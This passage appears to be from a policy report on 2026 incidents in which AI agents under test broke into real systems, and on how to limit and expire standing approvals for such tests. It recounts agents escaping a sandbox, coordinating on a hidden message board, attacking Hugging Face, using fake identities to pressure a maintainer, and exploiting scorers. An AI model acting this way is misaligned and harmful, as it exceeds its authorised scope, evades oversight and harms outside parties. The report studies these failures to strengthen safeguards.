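| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert about agent activity inside OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion and stops ExploitGym |

OpenAI's staff first saw agents on the internet about eight weeks before the company understood what had happened. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

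The decision on 27 June looks especially bad in hindsight because the responders already knew that agents were exchanging messages through the package service and using it to reach other parts of the network. This was evidence against the test design's assumption that agents working on separate tasks couldn't communicate. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand what the communication meant. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some early signals, and it has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run.

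OpenAI had fixed the flaws it knew about when the tests resumed on 7 July. An agent again reached the public internet, by a different route, shortly after midnight UTC, about three hours after the start of the earliest run that outside investigators later examined.

During May and June, while the first message board existed, OpenAI trained the research model behind most of the activity. Some training tasks had rewarded models for getting results through unintended tools, and in one of the runs that produced this model, it probed outside the task's bounds more often as training went on. Rebuilding the package service erased the old messages but didn't undo the training. OpenAI thinks this earlier experience probably made the agents more likely to think of a message board during the tests.

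During the intrusion, agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, gained administrator access to a cluster of its machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. They separately attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure and had administrator access to a research cluster by 19 July.

### Impossible tasks and a message board

Three researchers from METR and the non-profit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents behaved. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a small share of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched.

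About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models are comparable in scale, but OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and working with other agents, among other things, which may explain much of the difference. The published figures don't include the number of agents launched on each model, so nobody outside OpenAI can work out which model's agents were more likely to join.

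Many of the agents had tasks they couldn't complete. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, or 22%. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. On average, an unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as one that a model had solved.

Some of the unsolved tasks may be impossible. METR cites an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be attacked through the intended vulnerability, and the instructions ruled out any other method. An agent with a large budget and a task it couldn't legitimately finish had plenty of time to look for a way to cheat.

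OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to end up on the message board. Agents presumably spend longer on tasks they can't solve, so the 93% may partly reflect longer searching. OpenAI's figures don't separate the effect of extra time from the effect of being unable to solve the task.

METR and OpenAI emphasise different reasons for the agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions to the tasks. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, since many already had answers. Those agents had found their answers by a shortcut and expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject the answers. The scorer made no such check, and according to METR, the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks. OpenAI's summary also acknowledges this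 episode, so the difference is partly one of emphasis. Anyone approving the test would have found it hard to foresee that agents would attack another company to get around a check that didn't exist.

METR's report is good evidence of how the agents behaved between 7 and 13 July, but it is much less useful for judging OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI set the dates and could redact non-public information, although METR says the report notes every redaction important to its conclusions. The report did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards and investigation were. METR also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that the model's analysis was misleading. OpenAI is the only source on how the 27 June alert was handled.

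### AISI's test with the internet switched on

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and the incident involved no escape or accidental connection. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. The agents had to solve a simulated network attack, and AISI ran seven models on two versions of the exercise, for a total of 122 runs.

AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm, but notes that in several cases the outcome depended on an alert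 human.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 acted outside its task in about a fifth of its runs, so the figure of one in 23,500 is a poor guide to that model's behavior. A fifth is not a general rate for Mythos 5 either, because AISI tested one kind of task with the internet open, and the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used.

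AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and ended all the runs within an hour. The harmful activity had begun on 25 July, four days after OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face incident. That disclosure evidently hadn't been enough to stop a routine test with open internet access.

### The one Claude model that stopped

In Anthropic's first three incidents, each model found evidence that its target was real. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three, recognised this in all four of its runs and carried on. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its package would be unacceptable on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. The internal research model, the newest, realised that the system it had broken into was unconnected to the exercise and stopped without being told to.

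This pattern could mean that newer models behave better. Anthropic said it was consistent with that idea but warned that the incidents were isolated and "not part of a controlled, experimental comparison". The models had different tasks, targets and evidence. Even the newest model went further than Anthropic wanted before it stopped.

Later experiments weakened the case. Anthropic restarted the research model from points in its transcript and found that it usually continued the attack, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The January incident also fits poorly with a simple trend. Anthropic reports that the early version of Opus 4.6, which is older than the other three models, broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. It may have had no acceptable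 way to give up, like OpenAI's agents with impossible tasks.

A few of those OpenAI agents read the message board, described the activity as unethical and left. But METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and more than 90% joined in, although agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. A developer would therefore be unwise to rely on the model to stop itself when deciding whether to keep an approval in force.

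### Outgrown approvals or faulty set-ups

The tests behind these incidents may have been acceptable for the models of 2025 and then become dangerous as models improved. Or the set-ups may have been faulty from the start, with the model's strength a secondary factor. The difference matters for approvals because a company can repair a faulty set-up once, but has to keep reconsidering a judgement that depends on the model.

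AISI provides the most direct evidence of models outgrowing an approval, since it describes its own decisions and had little to gain by admitting to them. It states that it had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier generations of models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. It had also seen no clear need to tell models with alignment training to avoid manipulating people.

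OpenAI's account of its sandbox also fits this explanation. The company had tested and validated the sandbox before the incident, and agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws. OpenAI had based its network controls on its understanding of the threat at the time. The incident resembles the earlier hypothetical of a container with one obscure flaw.

Irregular likewise links the need for more carefully controlled test environments to models' growing capabilities, in a statement quoted in Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*. Irregular has a stake in this explanation, since the open connection was in its environments.

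Anthropic's incidents are much better evidence for faulty set-ups. The network was supposed to be sealed but wasn't, which would have been a fault whichever model was inside it. The models then got into real systems with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and didn't need the advanced abilities that set Mythos 5 apart. None of the prompts stated which systems were in scope. Checking the connection before each test would probably have prevented all four incidents, and Anthropic believes they would not have happened in properly isolated environments.

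OpenAI's and AISI's tests also had set-up faults. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks, let supposedly isolated agents share a package service and its credentials, and did not run its reasoning monitors on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it had already used knowledge of the incident to improve them. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. OpenAI, which reviewed the two actions by its own model, notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet. But AISI found that some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed to solve the task within them, so faulty prompts can't fully explain the behaviour.

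In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. After further analysis, it withdrew its strong claims about what the models believed and concluded that they had shown recklessness and biased reasoning. When Anthropic edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The open connection made the harm possible, but a better-behaved model in the same environment might have caused none.

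A faulty set-up best explains Anthropic's incidents, while AISI's is the clearest case of models outgrowing an approval. OpenAI's incident involved both problems. The agents needed considerable skill to get out of a tested sandbox, but broken tasks gave them a reason to try, and staff let the tests continue after the design had visibly failed. By 7 July, parts of OpenAI had direct evidence against the earlier judgement, so the problem was no longer just that it had gone out of date unnoticed.

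The explanations also overlap, because a fault may do no harm until a model is capable and persistent enough to exploit it. Running older models in the same faulty environments would help separate the explanations. Suppose Sonnet 3.7 had the same open connection, prompt and time as Opus 4.7. If it never attacked the real company, that would suggest that the newer model's abilities or habits had made a harmless mistake dangerous. If it attacked as often as Opus 4.7, the test had probably been unsafe since 2025.

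## Limiting an approval to the models it was tested on

On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight. Its engineers had reused guidance software from the older Ariane 4 that was sound for that rocket's flight path but not for the new one, and nobody had written down the conditions in which the software was safe. The invented approval record has a similar gap because it does not limit the approval to particular models.

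### The missing limit on Ariane 5

The unit that tracked Ariane 5's orientation and movement was almost identical to the one on Ariane 4, according to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996). Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so a related number the unit calculated grew too large for the format the software tried to store it in. The unit shut down. The backup ran the same software and failed at almost the same moment.

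The engineers had anticipated this type of error. They found seven variables that could cause it and protected four, leaving the other three unprotected to save processing capacity because they believed the values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked those three against trajectory data, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The assumption was hard to find in the large volume of documentation, so outside reviewers were unlikely to notice it.

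The supplier tested the unit rigorously, in some respects beyond what Ariane 5 required, but never for Ariane 5's flight path. A ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the fault. The board concluded that every mission-critical device should come with a "declaration of limitation", which would have let someone notice the mismatch before launch.

A model limit serves this purpose for a standing approval. OpenAI already does something similar for whole models. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, it documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions in which that justification may no longer hold. For the security-puzzle class, the arrival of a stronger model is an obvious condition to list.

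The comparison is imperfect because Ariane 5's designers knew the rocket's trajectory in advance and only had to compare it with a limit. A company about to load Model B has no equally reliable figure for what the model can do, so it has to choose something else to measure.

### Four ways to state the limit

| Type of limit | Possible entry in the invented record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Named model | Model A, checkpoint of 3 March only | Excludes every other model, even weaker ones |
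| Training compute | Models with up to twice Model A's effective compute | Misses skills that later training adds |
| Benchmark score | Models that solve no more than 11 of the 40 puzzles | Scores are noisy and depend on elicitation |
| Capability threshold | Models that can't find and exploit unknown flaws in hardened systems | Someone has to judge whether a model has crossed it |

Limiting an approval to a named checkpoint is the easiest limit to enforce, because software can compare the model file's digital fingerprint with the approved one and block the run if they differ. But a developer that produces new checkpoints every week would have to review experiments constantly. This limit also doesn't suit training, which changes the model at every step. A class of training runs needs an approved starting checkpoint and a cap on how much training may follow.

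A developer knows how much compute, or calculation, will go into training before the model exists, whereas the other two limits require a finished model or at least a testable checkpoint.

### Anthropic's fourfold rule

Anthropic used compute this way for whole models until early 2026. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model needed a comprehensive assessment for dangerous abilities if it was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had such an assessment. That meant at least one of two things:

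- The model had at least four times the effective compute of the earlier model, judged by its performance on tests in risky domains.
- Six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated.

If neither applied, no further testing was necessary, although the officer responsible for the policy could still order it.

Effective compute combines the amount of training compute with the efficiency of the training methods. A model has *K* times the effective compute of a baseline if it performs as well on the relevant tasks as the baseline would have with *K* times the training compute. If a developer doubles the training compute and makes its algorithms twice as efficient, effective compute quadruples.

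The rule worked like a standing approval with headroom, because it let through models somewhat stronger than the one Anthropic had tested. To justify headroom, a developer has to show that the tested model is a safe distance from danger and predict what the next increase in scale will bring. The first version of Anthropic's policy called for a sixfold buffer, but on the policy's web page, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its evaluations in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish that buffer. Anthropic's techniques also couldn't give confident predictions, so it relied on observation and rough estimates. In 2024 it thought the risk was minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. One limitation listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

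Version 2.2 also had stricter limits for models near a threshold. If a model was just below one, Anthropic could allow less than the default fourfold increase. If a model needed stronger security than Anthropic had in place, the company would not train any model with equal or greater effective compute.

How long fourfold headroom lasts depends on how fast models improve. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an illustrative year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple, a ninefold rise overall. At that steady rate, a fourfold rise takes about seven and a half months, so the six-month condition would apply first. Similarly, the Korean company Naver aims to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). At the same rate, a sixfold rise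 takes nearly ten months. Thresholds this high would mostly be triggered by sudden jumps, such as a new model much bigger than the last.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped the fourfold rule. Under version 3.4, in force since July, it publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also publishes an analysis when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For a model used only inside the company, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after deciding that the model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Anthropic makes these judgements itself, and has not replaced the fourfold rule with another multiple.

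The change has some merit, because effective compute was always a rough measure. In version 2.2, Anthropic called the concept "fairly new" and planned to track it during pretraining, the first and broadest round of training. But much of what makes a model dangerous in an agent test can come from later training, such as the training for persistence that OpenAI gave the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

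"Significantly more capable" is a poor limit for a standing approval. A researcher who wants to swap in Model B has an interest in deciding that it isn't significantly better, and the phrase gives no test that could prove the researcher wrong. Version 3.4's provision for grouping models is more useful. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together but must justify each grouping. A team that wants its approval to cover several models could likewise be required to justify grouping them.

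A company can also check directly for changes in its training methods. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic now assesses the safety of significant algorithmic advances before it uses them in training. This assessment would catch a change in training method that doesn't affect the compute figure.

### Scores and thresholds

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are well behind the leading ones, states limits as benchmark scores. If a model reaches the limit on any listed test, the company must begin more thorough evaluations. The template leaves the limits blank but gives reference scores. On a set of questions about laboratory protocols, for example, human experts scored 79% and GPT-4o scored 57.4%, and METR suggests choosing a limit well below both. The coding company Magic committed to a limit of 50%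 on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench.

Like proxy tasks, benchmarks are better at ruling out a dangerous capability than at establishing that a model has it. OpenAI makes the same point about some of its own evaluations. A model limit only requires ruling out the capability, so benchmarks suit it reasonably well.

However, a limit equal to the tested model's own score would work badly. Suppose Model A's true success rate is 11 in 40 and the puzzles behave like independent trials. On a retest, Model A would solve 12 or more about 40% of the time and exceed the limit. A better model that solves 16 on average would pass about 7% of the time. Repeating the test several times or using more puzzles would reduce both errors.

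General benchmarks can also understate the danger of a specialized model. A small model trained intensively on hacking might score poorly on everything else and still be the most dangerous one to put in the container. METR's template deals with a similar problem by denying its lighter route to any model specially trained on chemical or biological data, whatever its scores.

Capability thresholds avoid some of these problems because they describe the danger itself. For example, the *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers for loss of control. A model in the middle tier can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. An approval that relies on such monitors could exclude any model in that tier or above, and the reason for the limit would be clear.

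But someone has to decide which tier a model is in. OpenAI describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Tiers are also broad, so one model could be able to escape a container that another model in the same tier could not.

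The most workable approach is probably to limit an approval to a list of checkpoints, which software can enforce, and to use scores, compute and thresholds as evidence for adding a checkpoint to the list. A weaker model could then be added with little effort, while a stronger one would need re-validation.

### OpenAI's rules for Sol and Astra

OpenAI's August rules for research workloads set different safeguards for different models. They require monitoring of training and evaluations with tools for models of "Sol capability or higher". Since 7 August, Astra has needed monitoring whenever it is used with tools.

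Before these changes, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on frontier training runs and on models in use inside the company, which it considered the riskiest workloads. It did not monitor every run with tools. The Hugging Face incident showed that an evaluation could be just as dangerous.

OpenAI's new monitoring inspects the model's internal activity at every token it generates and passes possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the full sequence of actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. It estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored work uses to run models. That gives a company a good reason not to monitor its weakest models, and therefore to sort experiments by model.

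The words "or higher" are the best feature of these rules because they automatically apply the stricter treatment to new, more capable models. If the rules named only Sol, a stronger model with a different name would be exempt until somebody noticed and updated them. The extra monitoring for Astra has no such wording, so Astra's successor would have to meet the Sol requirement but not the Astra one unless OpenAI extended it. OpenAI would probably do so, but an approval should not depend on somebody remembering to update it.

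OpenAI's August post doesn't define "Sol capability" by a score or any other test. This hardly matters for a new flagship, but it does for a small model that is better than Sol at programming and worse at other tasks, or for an older model with much better tools. The rule that all cyber-related work gets the strictest security covers some of these cases, because it applies to every model.

An ordinary standing approval could use the same approach. The security-puzzle class might allow Model A with the current safeguards, allow somewhat stronger models with continuous monitoring and tighter isolation, and exclude anything stronger until someone has reviewed it. OpenAI's published rules have no such upper limit.

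### What counts as a changed model

People can easily get around a limit by accident if they disagree about what counts as a new model. The table lists seven changes that can invalidate earlier test results. The defaults in the last column are suggestions, since no developer seems to publish its own defaults for experiment classes.

| Change | Why the earlier result may not hold | Suggested default |
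|---|---|---|
| New pretraining | Any ability or habit may differ | Outside the approval |
| Later checkpoint | A newer Mythos Preview checkpoint completed a test range that no model had finished before | Outside until someone repeats the scored tests |
| Fine-tuning | A narrow dataset can change behaviour broadly | Covered only for named datasets and a set amount of training |
| Distillation | A small model can acquire a larger one's skills for little compute | Judged by scores, never by size or compute |
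| New tools | The model can reach systems or complete steps that it couldn't before | Covered only for listed tools |
| More reasoning time | Recent models gain disproportionately from larger budgets | Covered up to a cap on tokens |
| Safeguards removed | The model attempts what it used to refuse | Covered only with the safeguards in the test |

Developers already treat several of these changes as reasons to reassess a model before release. In the examples METR collects, OpenAI lists enabling fine-tuning, releasing a model's weights, adding significant features, and unexpected increases in a distilled model's ability. Google DeepMind reassesses later versions of a model if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. California's frontier AI law requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments for a new model or a "substantially modified version"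 of an existing one.

The last row of the table is easy to overlook because removing safeguards doesn't make a model more capable. In the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI intentionally left its deployment safeguards off because it was testing cyber ability. Good behavior by the released version of a model is therefore weak evidence that the version in the container will behave well.

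One way to avoid repeated reviews is to assume in the original review that small fine-tunes will happen. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) classified a model by what it could do after improvements, including fine-tuning, better prompts and tools, that cost less than 1% of its total training cost. If the invented company had tested Model A after a serious attempt to improve it in this way, the approval could reasonably cover ordinary fine-tunes of Model A. It still wouldn't cover training that changes how the model tends to behave, because a cheap fine-tune can make a model behave much worse without making it more capable.

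Small changes also add up. Suppose a team accepts each new checkpoint that scores no more than 10% above the previous one. After ten checkpoints, the score could be 2.6 times the original. Anthropic's fourfold rule avoided this problem by comparing each model with the last one that had been through a comprehensive assessment. An approval should likewise require teams to compare each new checkpoint with the model they tested.

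### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, has a detailed rule for when a developer may rely on an earlier assessment. The rule applies to models on the European market, so using it for internal experiments would extend it beyond its intended scope.

The developer starts with a safe reference model, which should normally have been through a full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The developer also has to know the reference model well enough to make a comparison. A newer model can count as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

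- The developer can't foresee any materially different way in which the newer model could cause the harm.
- The newer model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from small differences that don't materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that would be likely to raise the risk.

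The developer must leave a margin for measurement error and missing information. In return, it can skip some of the most demanding work for that risk, notably evaluation by independent outside experts, but it must still do its own assessment of the model.

The first and third conditions make this rule much better than a simple score limit. A distilled version of Model A that solves 8 of the 40 puzzles would qualify on its score alone, but it fails the third condition if the team distilled it on transcripts of successful hacking. Model B clearly fails because it has new pretraining and a higher score.

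G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, uses a cruder version. Under its policy, as quoted by METR, G42 presumes that a model is below a danger threshold if it does worse on relevant public benchmarks than another organisation's model that is definitely below the threshold. METR's own template also allows a developer to argue from a comparison of general capabilities with an already evaluated model. Neither approach covers models' tendencies, which the incidents of 2026 suggest are the hardest thing to compare. Anthropic's checks before release missed how prone Mythos 5 was to attack outside systems, so a developer could honestly report no known difference from an earlier model when there was one.

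### How nuclear reactors sort new experiments

Nuclear operators have long had to decide which experiments fit within an existing permission. A US regulation, 10 CFR 50.59, lets the operator of a licensed reactor make changes and run tests that its safety analysis doesn't describe without first obtaining a licence amendment, but only under certain conditions. The operator has to answer a list of questions, which in condensed form are:

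- Would the test require a change to the technical specifications, the binding operating limits attached to the licence?
- Would it cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or consequences of an accident or equipment malfunction that the operator has already analysed?
- Could it create a different type of accident, or a malfunction with a different result?
- Would it exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material?
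- Would it depart from the methods of calculation on which the safety analysis rests?

If the answer to any of these questions is yes, the operator needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. If every answer is no, the operator can go ahead but has to keep a written explanation and report periodically to the Commission.

University reactors have an additional approval process for experiments. Under ANSI/ANS-15.1, a US standard for the technical specifications of research reactors, a review group examines each new experiment or "class of experiments", and a senior manager approves it in writing. A substantive change to an approved experiment needs the same review and approval. A more junior manager can approve a minor change that doesn't significantly alter the experiment.

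A typical class might be the irradiation of small, sealed samples to find out what they contain. Researchers can irradiate more samples without another committee meeting as long as each one stays within limits such as those on the quantity of explosive material and the effect on the chain reaction. Those limits depend on what the sample could do in the reactor, not on its name or owner.

AI developers could copy much of 50.59. Its questions would lead reviewers to examine the safety argument even when few details of the experiment have changed. Model B could plausibly make an escape more likely, and it could cause a kind of accident that nobody analysed for Model A, such as agents using a shared package service to reach the internet. Either possibility would make replacing Model A with Model B a substantive change.

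### Where the reactor comparison breaks down

Reactor staff can usually answer their safety questions before an experiment starts. They can use a sample's mass and composition to calculate how much it will affect the chain reaction, then check the result at low power. The sample will also behave the same way from one week to the next, and it can't search for weaknesses in its containment as an AI model might.

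Developers may not know whether a new model brings "more than a minimal increase." They can't calculate a model's abilities from its size, and even careful tests give only a lower bound. To find out, the company has to run Model B on hacking tasks, which is what it needs permission to do. This testing carries real risk, since the tests behind the incidents of 2026 were also meant to measure ability. OpenAI attributed incidents at two of its outside testers to a combination of test configurations and the advancing abilities of recent models.

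The first tests of a new model therefore need a separate approval, with stricter containment than the class that their results will inform. OpenAI moved in this direction when it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level, using isolated testing environments and restricting access to networks and tools. A developer can also start with short, closely supervised runs, much as reactor staff check a sample at low power, although good results from short runs are weaker evidence about long ones.

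The nuclear rule is still useful when nobody knows the answer, because it puts the burden of proof on the operator, who can't use the exemption without justifying a "no" in writing. AI developers have adopted the same principle for whole models. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic would treat a model as having crossed a threshold if the company couldn't show otherwise, and OpenAI has treated models as having crossed one without direct evidence that they had. For an experiment class, uncertainty about whether Model B could escape should have the same effect as a "yes".

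If every standing approval were limited to the models it was tested on, each new model would suspend them all, and the queue of reviews would return. Developers can avoid this by basing each class's limit on why that class is safe. A multiple-choice test with no tools and no reduced safeguards gives even a very capable model little opportunity to do harm while it runs, so the approval can cover models far more capable than the one tested. The security-puzzle class is considered safe because Model A failed to escape, so its limit should be Model A.

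## Expiry dates for standing approvals

A model limit fails if nobody notices that a new model has exceeded it, or if the original tests underestimated the model. An expiry date guards against both problems because it forces a review even when everyone thinks nothing has changed.

A sunset clause also makes the owner of a class responsible for showing again that it is safe. If the owner of the security-puzzle class hasn't done so by the set date, the experiments stop. Without the clause, they would continue until somebody suspected a problem, collected evidence and persuaded colleagues to stop work they depend on. It makes sense to give the owner this job, because the owner knows the experiments best and loses the most if nobody does the work.

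A sunset clause might have prevented AISI's incident. If its permission for open internet access had expired every few months, someone would have had to argue for giving Mythos 5 the same access as earlier models, though they might have succeeded.

Expiry dates work only if experiments stop when their approval expires. The software that launches experiments can refuse any job whose approval has expired, even if a renewal is pending.

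### Dates, run counts and events

An approval can end on a date, after a certain number of runs, or when something specific happens.

A fixed date is the simplest expiry trigger because nobody has to detect a change. It also covers slow changes that no single person would report, such as better prompts, a shared folder someone added in May, or the departure of the engineer who understood the container. But a fixed date isn't tied to model releases. In the invented example, Model B arrives in June, and an approval that expires on 31 December could leave it running under the old approval for six months.

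A run count limits how much can go wrong before somebody looks again. The invented record allows 5,000 runs a month, or about 50,000 between March and December, based on 200 failed escape attempts. A statistical rule of thumb is that if something has not happened in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*, which is 1.5% for 200 attempts. If Model A tried to escape in every run, 5,000 runs at that rate would produce 75 escapes. It would try in few ordinary runs, so the real number should be far lower, but the record has no evidence of how often it tries.

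A limit on the number of runs has a loophole, since a 30-hour run counts the same as a ten-minute one. A cap on total tokens would close it. Thousands of uneventful runs are evidence for renewal only if someone would have noticed a bad one. Anthropic's cyber tests continued for at least six months after their first known failure before anyone found it.

Expiry triggered by events follows the danger most closely, provided that people recognise those events. OpenAI's staff let their test continue after the alert of 27 June, and AISI left its agents' internet access open after OpenAI's disclosure. A company that relied only on events would depend on the judgement that failed in both cases.

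The three work best together, with the approval ending at whichever comes first.

### Calculating a length

Suppose a class covers a range of models, and the developer's evidence shows that its experiments would stay safe with models up to *m* times as capable as the one tested. If the capability of new models doubles every *D* days, then after *t* days the newest are 2^(*t*/*D*) times as capable as the tested one. They reach the limit of the evidence when 2^(*t*/*D*) = *m*, which takes *D* × log₂(*m*) days.

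This is too generous for two reasons. Tests understate ability, so if better elicitation could make the tested model *e* times as able as it looked, the real headroom is only *m*/*e*. And if the review takes *r* days, the evidence is already that old when someone signs the approval. The approval can therefore last

*T* = *D* × log₂(*m*/*e*) − *r*

days from the signature. Work on the renewal has to begin *r* days before the end, or the experiments will stop while the team waits.

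If *m* = 4, *e* = 2 and *r* = 30, the headroom after the allowance for elicitation is one doubling. METR estimated in January 2026 that the length of task AI agents can complete had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, an approval would last 59 days. If the doubling time were four months, slightly faster than AISI's February estimate for hacking tasks, it would last 92 days.

| Evidence covers models up to (*m*) | Elicitation factor (*e*) | *T*, four-month doubling | *T*, 89-day doubling |
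|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as able | 2 | No approval | No approval |
| 4 times | 3 | 21 days | 7 days |
| 4 times | 2 | 92 days | 59 days |
| 8 times | 2 | 214 days | 148 days |
| 16 times | 2 | 336 days | 237 days |

The result is very sensitive to *e*, the number developers know least about. Raising *e* from 2 to 3 cuts a three-month approval to three weeks. With *e* = 2 and a 30-day review, a one-year approval requires evidence covering models about 19 times as able as the tested one with a four-month doubling time, and about 43 times as able at METR's rate. It's hard to imagine a developer having such evidence for a class that is safe only because the model is weak.

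The formula is only a guide, mainly because the ability of the models a company uses doesn't rise smoothly. Model A will be no stronger in July than in March. If the approval covers only Model A, the evidence may weaken slowly, as elicitation improves and the set-up changes. But if the company switches to a much stronger model ten days after signing, a 59-day approval will be wrong for its remaining 49 days. An approval with an expiry date therefore still needs a model limit.

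Task length is also a poor measure of danger. As the earlier 32-step example showed, one rise in ability can make almost no practical difference while the next leads to several completed attacks a month. A doubling of task length could have either effect. Some dangerous actions, such as exploiting a weak password, are short.

The calculation is more useful for spotting dates that are clearly too late. The invented company tested Model A on 3 March. With *m* = 4 and *e* = 2, evidence meant to cover later models would expire around the end of May at METR's rate, or in early July at the slower one, but the record gives an expiry date of 31 December. A better entry would be "31 May, 10,000 runs, or any new model, new tool or relevant incident, whichever comes first". The 10,000 figure is a judgement, since nothing in the record supports a precise number.

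### The exemption that covered the Macondo well

US environmental law has used something like standing approvals since the 1970s. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions, but an agency can use a categorical exclusion to exempt a category of actions that normally has no significant effect. Officials still check each action for "extraordinary circumstances" that might make it more harmful than usual. In *Establishing, Revising, Adopting, and Applying Categorical Exclusions*, Scarlett (2026) counts more than 2,000 exclusions at over 80 agencies. She chairs the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the system.

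On 20 April 2010, the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded above BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven people and causing an enormous oil spill. The regulator, the Minerals Management Service, had approved BP's exploration plan and drilling permits under exclusions dating from 1981 and 1986, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies* (2010). Deepwater drilling became widespread only later. Of the 3,754 wells that companies drilled in more than 1,000 feet of water between 1974 and 2010, roughly nine in ten came after 1986. The Deepwater Horizon sank in nearly 5,000 feet of water.

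The exclusion for exploration plans didn't apply to "relatively untested deepwater" or to facilities using "new or unusual technology". But it set no fixed depth, so as companies drilled more deep wells, officials could reasonably have come to regard deep water as tested. An AI approval that excludes "significantly more capable" models has the same weakness, because people's idea of a normal model changes with each release.

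The age of the exclusions was only part of the problem, because MMS had reviewed offshore drilling fairly often. Congressional Research Service's *The 2010 Oil Spill* lists four environmental reviews relevant to the well, including two full impact statements. However, the later reviews relied heavily on the earlier ones:

- In October 2007 MMS looked for information that had emerged since its impact statement of that April and found nothing new. None of its 2007 reviews incorporated three reports on deepwater risks published between 2002 and 2005.
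- The impact statement for the Gulf lease sales considered spills of more than 1,000 and more than 10,000 barrels. BP's own plan gave a worst case of 162,000 barrels a day.
- MMS left a nine-month blowout off Mexico in 1979 out of its spill probabilities because it had happened outside US waters.
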